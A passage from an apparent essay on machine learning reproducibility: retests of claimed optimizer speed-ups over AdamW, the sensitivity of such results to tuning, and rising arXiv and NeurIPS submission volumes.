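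These retests are all old, and other architectures replaced the LSTM in language modelling long ago. But the retests show that unreliable comparisons were common years before AI tools could write papers.

### Are the new optimizers really twice as fast?

More recent evidence comes from optimizers, the rules for adjusting a network's internal numbers after each training step. AdamW has been the standard for language models for years, and many papers have reported replacements that need only half as much training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

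For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it clearly lowered the loss, and kept cycling through the settings until no change helped. They used these results to predict good settings for the largest model, where a full search for every optimizer would have taken too much compute.

Many earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. Many of the proposed replacements for AdamW were supposed to provide a speed-up of that size.

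*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), for example, reports a nearly twofold speed-up from giving different parts of a network different learning rates. Wen and colleagues list it among the papers that used the GPT-3 recipe, but they didn't retest its method, so some of the gain may be real.

With AdamW properly tuned, no alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast. For models of up to 520 million parameters, the results were:

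| Type of optimizer | Examples | Speed compared with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Treats each layer's numbers as a grid and adjusts them together | Muon, Soap, Kron, Scion | About 1.3 times |
| Reduces random variation between steps | NAdamW, Mars, Cautious | Usually faster, but less than 1.2 times on average |
| Saves memory | Lion, Adam-mini | At most 5% slower, sometimes slightly faster |
| Estimates how sharply the loss curves | Sophia | No significant speed-up |

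Most of the methods meant to save time did save some, but much less than their inventors had claimed. Soap's claimed speedup of 1.4 times came closest to the retest, and its inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate. A detail unrelated to the new method can therefore distort even a careful comparison.

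The gains also shrank as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and Soap were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. After training on eight times the recommended amount of text, the Muon model averaged 67.0% on ten sets of questions and the AdamW model 67.2%. Wen and colleagues measured speed by how much text a model needed, but each step of Muon or Soap also takes slightly more calculation. If it takes 5% more, a 1.1-fold speedup measured in text is only about a 1.05-fold speedup measured in compute.

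### A second retest gives a different answer

Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains need not shrink as models grow. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers used formulas to adjust the learning rate and another setting as the network grew. When they scaled these settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared.

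The answer is so sensitive because a language model's loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If the loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, where *C* is the compute, then for small changes

$$\frac{\Delta C}{C} \approx -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

Qiu and colleagues cite estimates of α as low as 0.05. At that value, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. A slightly wrong learning rate could therefore make a method look 1.4 times faster than it is, or hide a real speed-up of that size.

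Wen and colleagues ran a full search to check the settings they had predicted for the largest model, but only for AdamW. Muon's predicted settings may have been worse, in which case the retest favoured AdamW. Neither team tested models much larger than about a billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading models. At about a billion parameters, the speed-up is probably between 1.1 and 1.4, which is useful but well short of two.

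Which optimizer is better can also depend on how many chips it runs on. According to Wen and colleagues, a team led by Semenov found at about the same time that Mars and another optimizer beat Muon. Semenov's most thorough tests processed 20,000 or 100,000 tokens per training step, probably because the team was using no more than eight GPUs. Wen's group used at least 400,000, which suited its larger system. Small batches make each step noisier, and Mars is good at reducing noise, so both results can be right.

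### Small changes that lasted

AdamW was a small improvement that has held up unusually well. It modified Adam, a popular optimizer from 2014, by separating the step that shrinks a network's parameters from the step that corrects its errors. Years of attempts to replace AdamW have produced modest gains at best.

Narang's retest also found that SwiGLU and RMSNorm helped. Gundlach's team later tested both using different code and found that each saved compute, but only a little. Muon is a more recent candidate. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model with about a trillion parameters, trained it with a version of Muon. They were evidently willing to risk a very expensive training run on Muon, though that doesn't show how much compute it saved.

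These retests don't give a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, because researchers usually retest areas where they already suspect a problem. The results also depend on what counts as holding up. In Wen's comparison, most of the time-saving optimizers beat a well-tuned older one, at least on small models, but none delivered a twofold speed-up.

### Can a field live with many failures?

Perhaps a high failure rate doesn't matter. Suppose 1,000 papers each propose a change that is supposed to save 10% of the compute, and only 30 of the changes work. If those 30 savings were independent, they would together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 24. Real gains overlap, as Gundlach's experiments showed, but even a fraction of that reduction would justify many failed papers. The transformer, a real successor to the LSTM, appeared within weeks of the study by Melis and colleagues,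 which retested two supposed successors and found them no better than the LSTM.

The 30 good changes are hard to find. If a company ran all 1,000 changes through a quick test that passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, it would approve 24 good changes and about 48 bad ones, so two-thirds of its choices would be mistakes. A second, independent test with the same pass rates would reduce those 72 to about 19 good changes and two or three bad ones.

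So a field can tolerate many failed variants if people retest the promising ones fairly. Without retests, readers have to guess which variants work. Wen and colleagues think poor comparisons have made developers distrust new optimizers in general, which would delay the good ones too. This is a good reason to publish retests, and NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* encourages detailed studies of how existing methods behave and where they fail. It is a weaker reason to publish every variant, because somebody has to test each one.

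### More papers than ever

That number is growing quickly. According to Boboris, arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics and other subjects as well as machine learning, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. Monthly submissions doubled over the next eight years, growing about 10% a year. They then nearly doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year, to reach 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in the AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Avasthi.

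arXiv calls its October limit of two papers a month a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Authors can have only three submissions under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the monthly total. The September papers generated almost 9,000 support requests. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors were sending in many poor papers and taking up much of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

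Despite the cap, submissions rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. It's too early to say whether the cap has slowed growth, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

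Conferences are under similar pressure. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives the acceptance rate as 24.52%, about the same as in earlier years. At a constant rate, doubling the number of submissions doubles the number of accepted papers, whether or not the field has produced twice as many good results.

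A NeurIPS fact sheet lists 21,921 technical reviewers, roughly one for each submission. If every paper needs four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four. Reviewers have only a few weeks and can't be expected to retrain a language model to check whether a paper tuned AdamW properly.

Peer reviewers often disagree about which papers to accept. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS (then called NIPS) gave a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of quality, but it can't replace retesting a paper's results.

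AI-written papers are a problem here too. NeurIPS planned to ask for evidence of substantial human work on 123 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Those were 12.7% of the track's submissions. The figure probably doesn't apply to the main track, because an opinion piece is much easier to generate than a set of experiments.

### Is this volume normal?

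arXiv has grown much faster in the last two years than in the previous eight, and the cause has probably changed too. In the twentieth century the literature grew mainly because there were more scientists, but Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author. People who defend today's volume by saying that science has always produced many small papers are therefore comparing it with a period when each scientist wrote fewer.

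Some of the extra papers may still be useful. Some researchers may be finishing sound work faster, and a submission count includes careful retests as well as useless variants. The recent increase in submissions also didn't cause the weak comparisons in machine learning, since Melis and Musgrave found them when arXiv was receiving far fewer papers.

AI tools could also speed up fair comparisons. Tuning settings is the slow part of a retest. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune a single LSTM, and trying every combination of five values for each of its six main settings would have taken 15,625. Agents were very good at tuning in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments.
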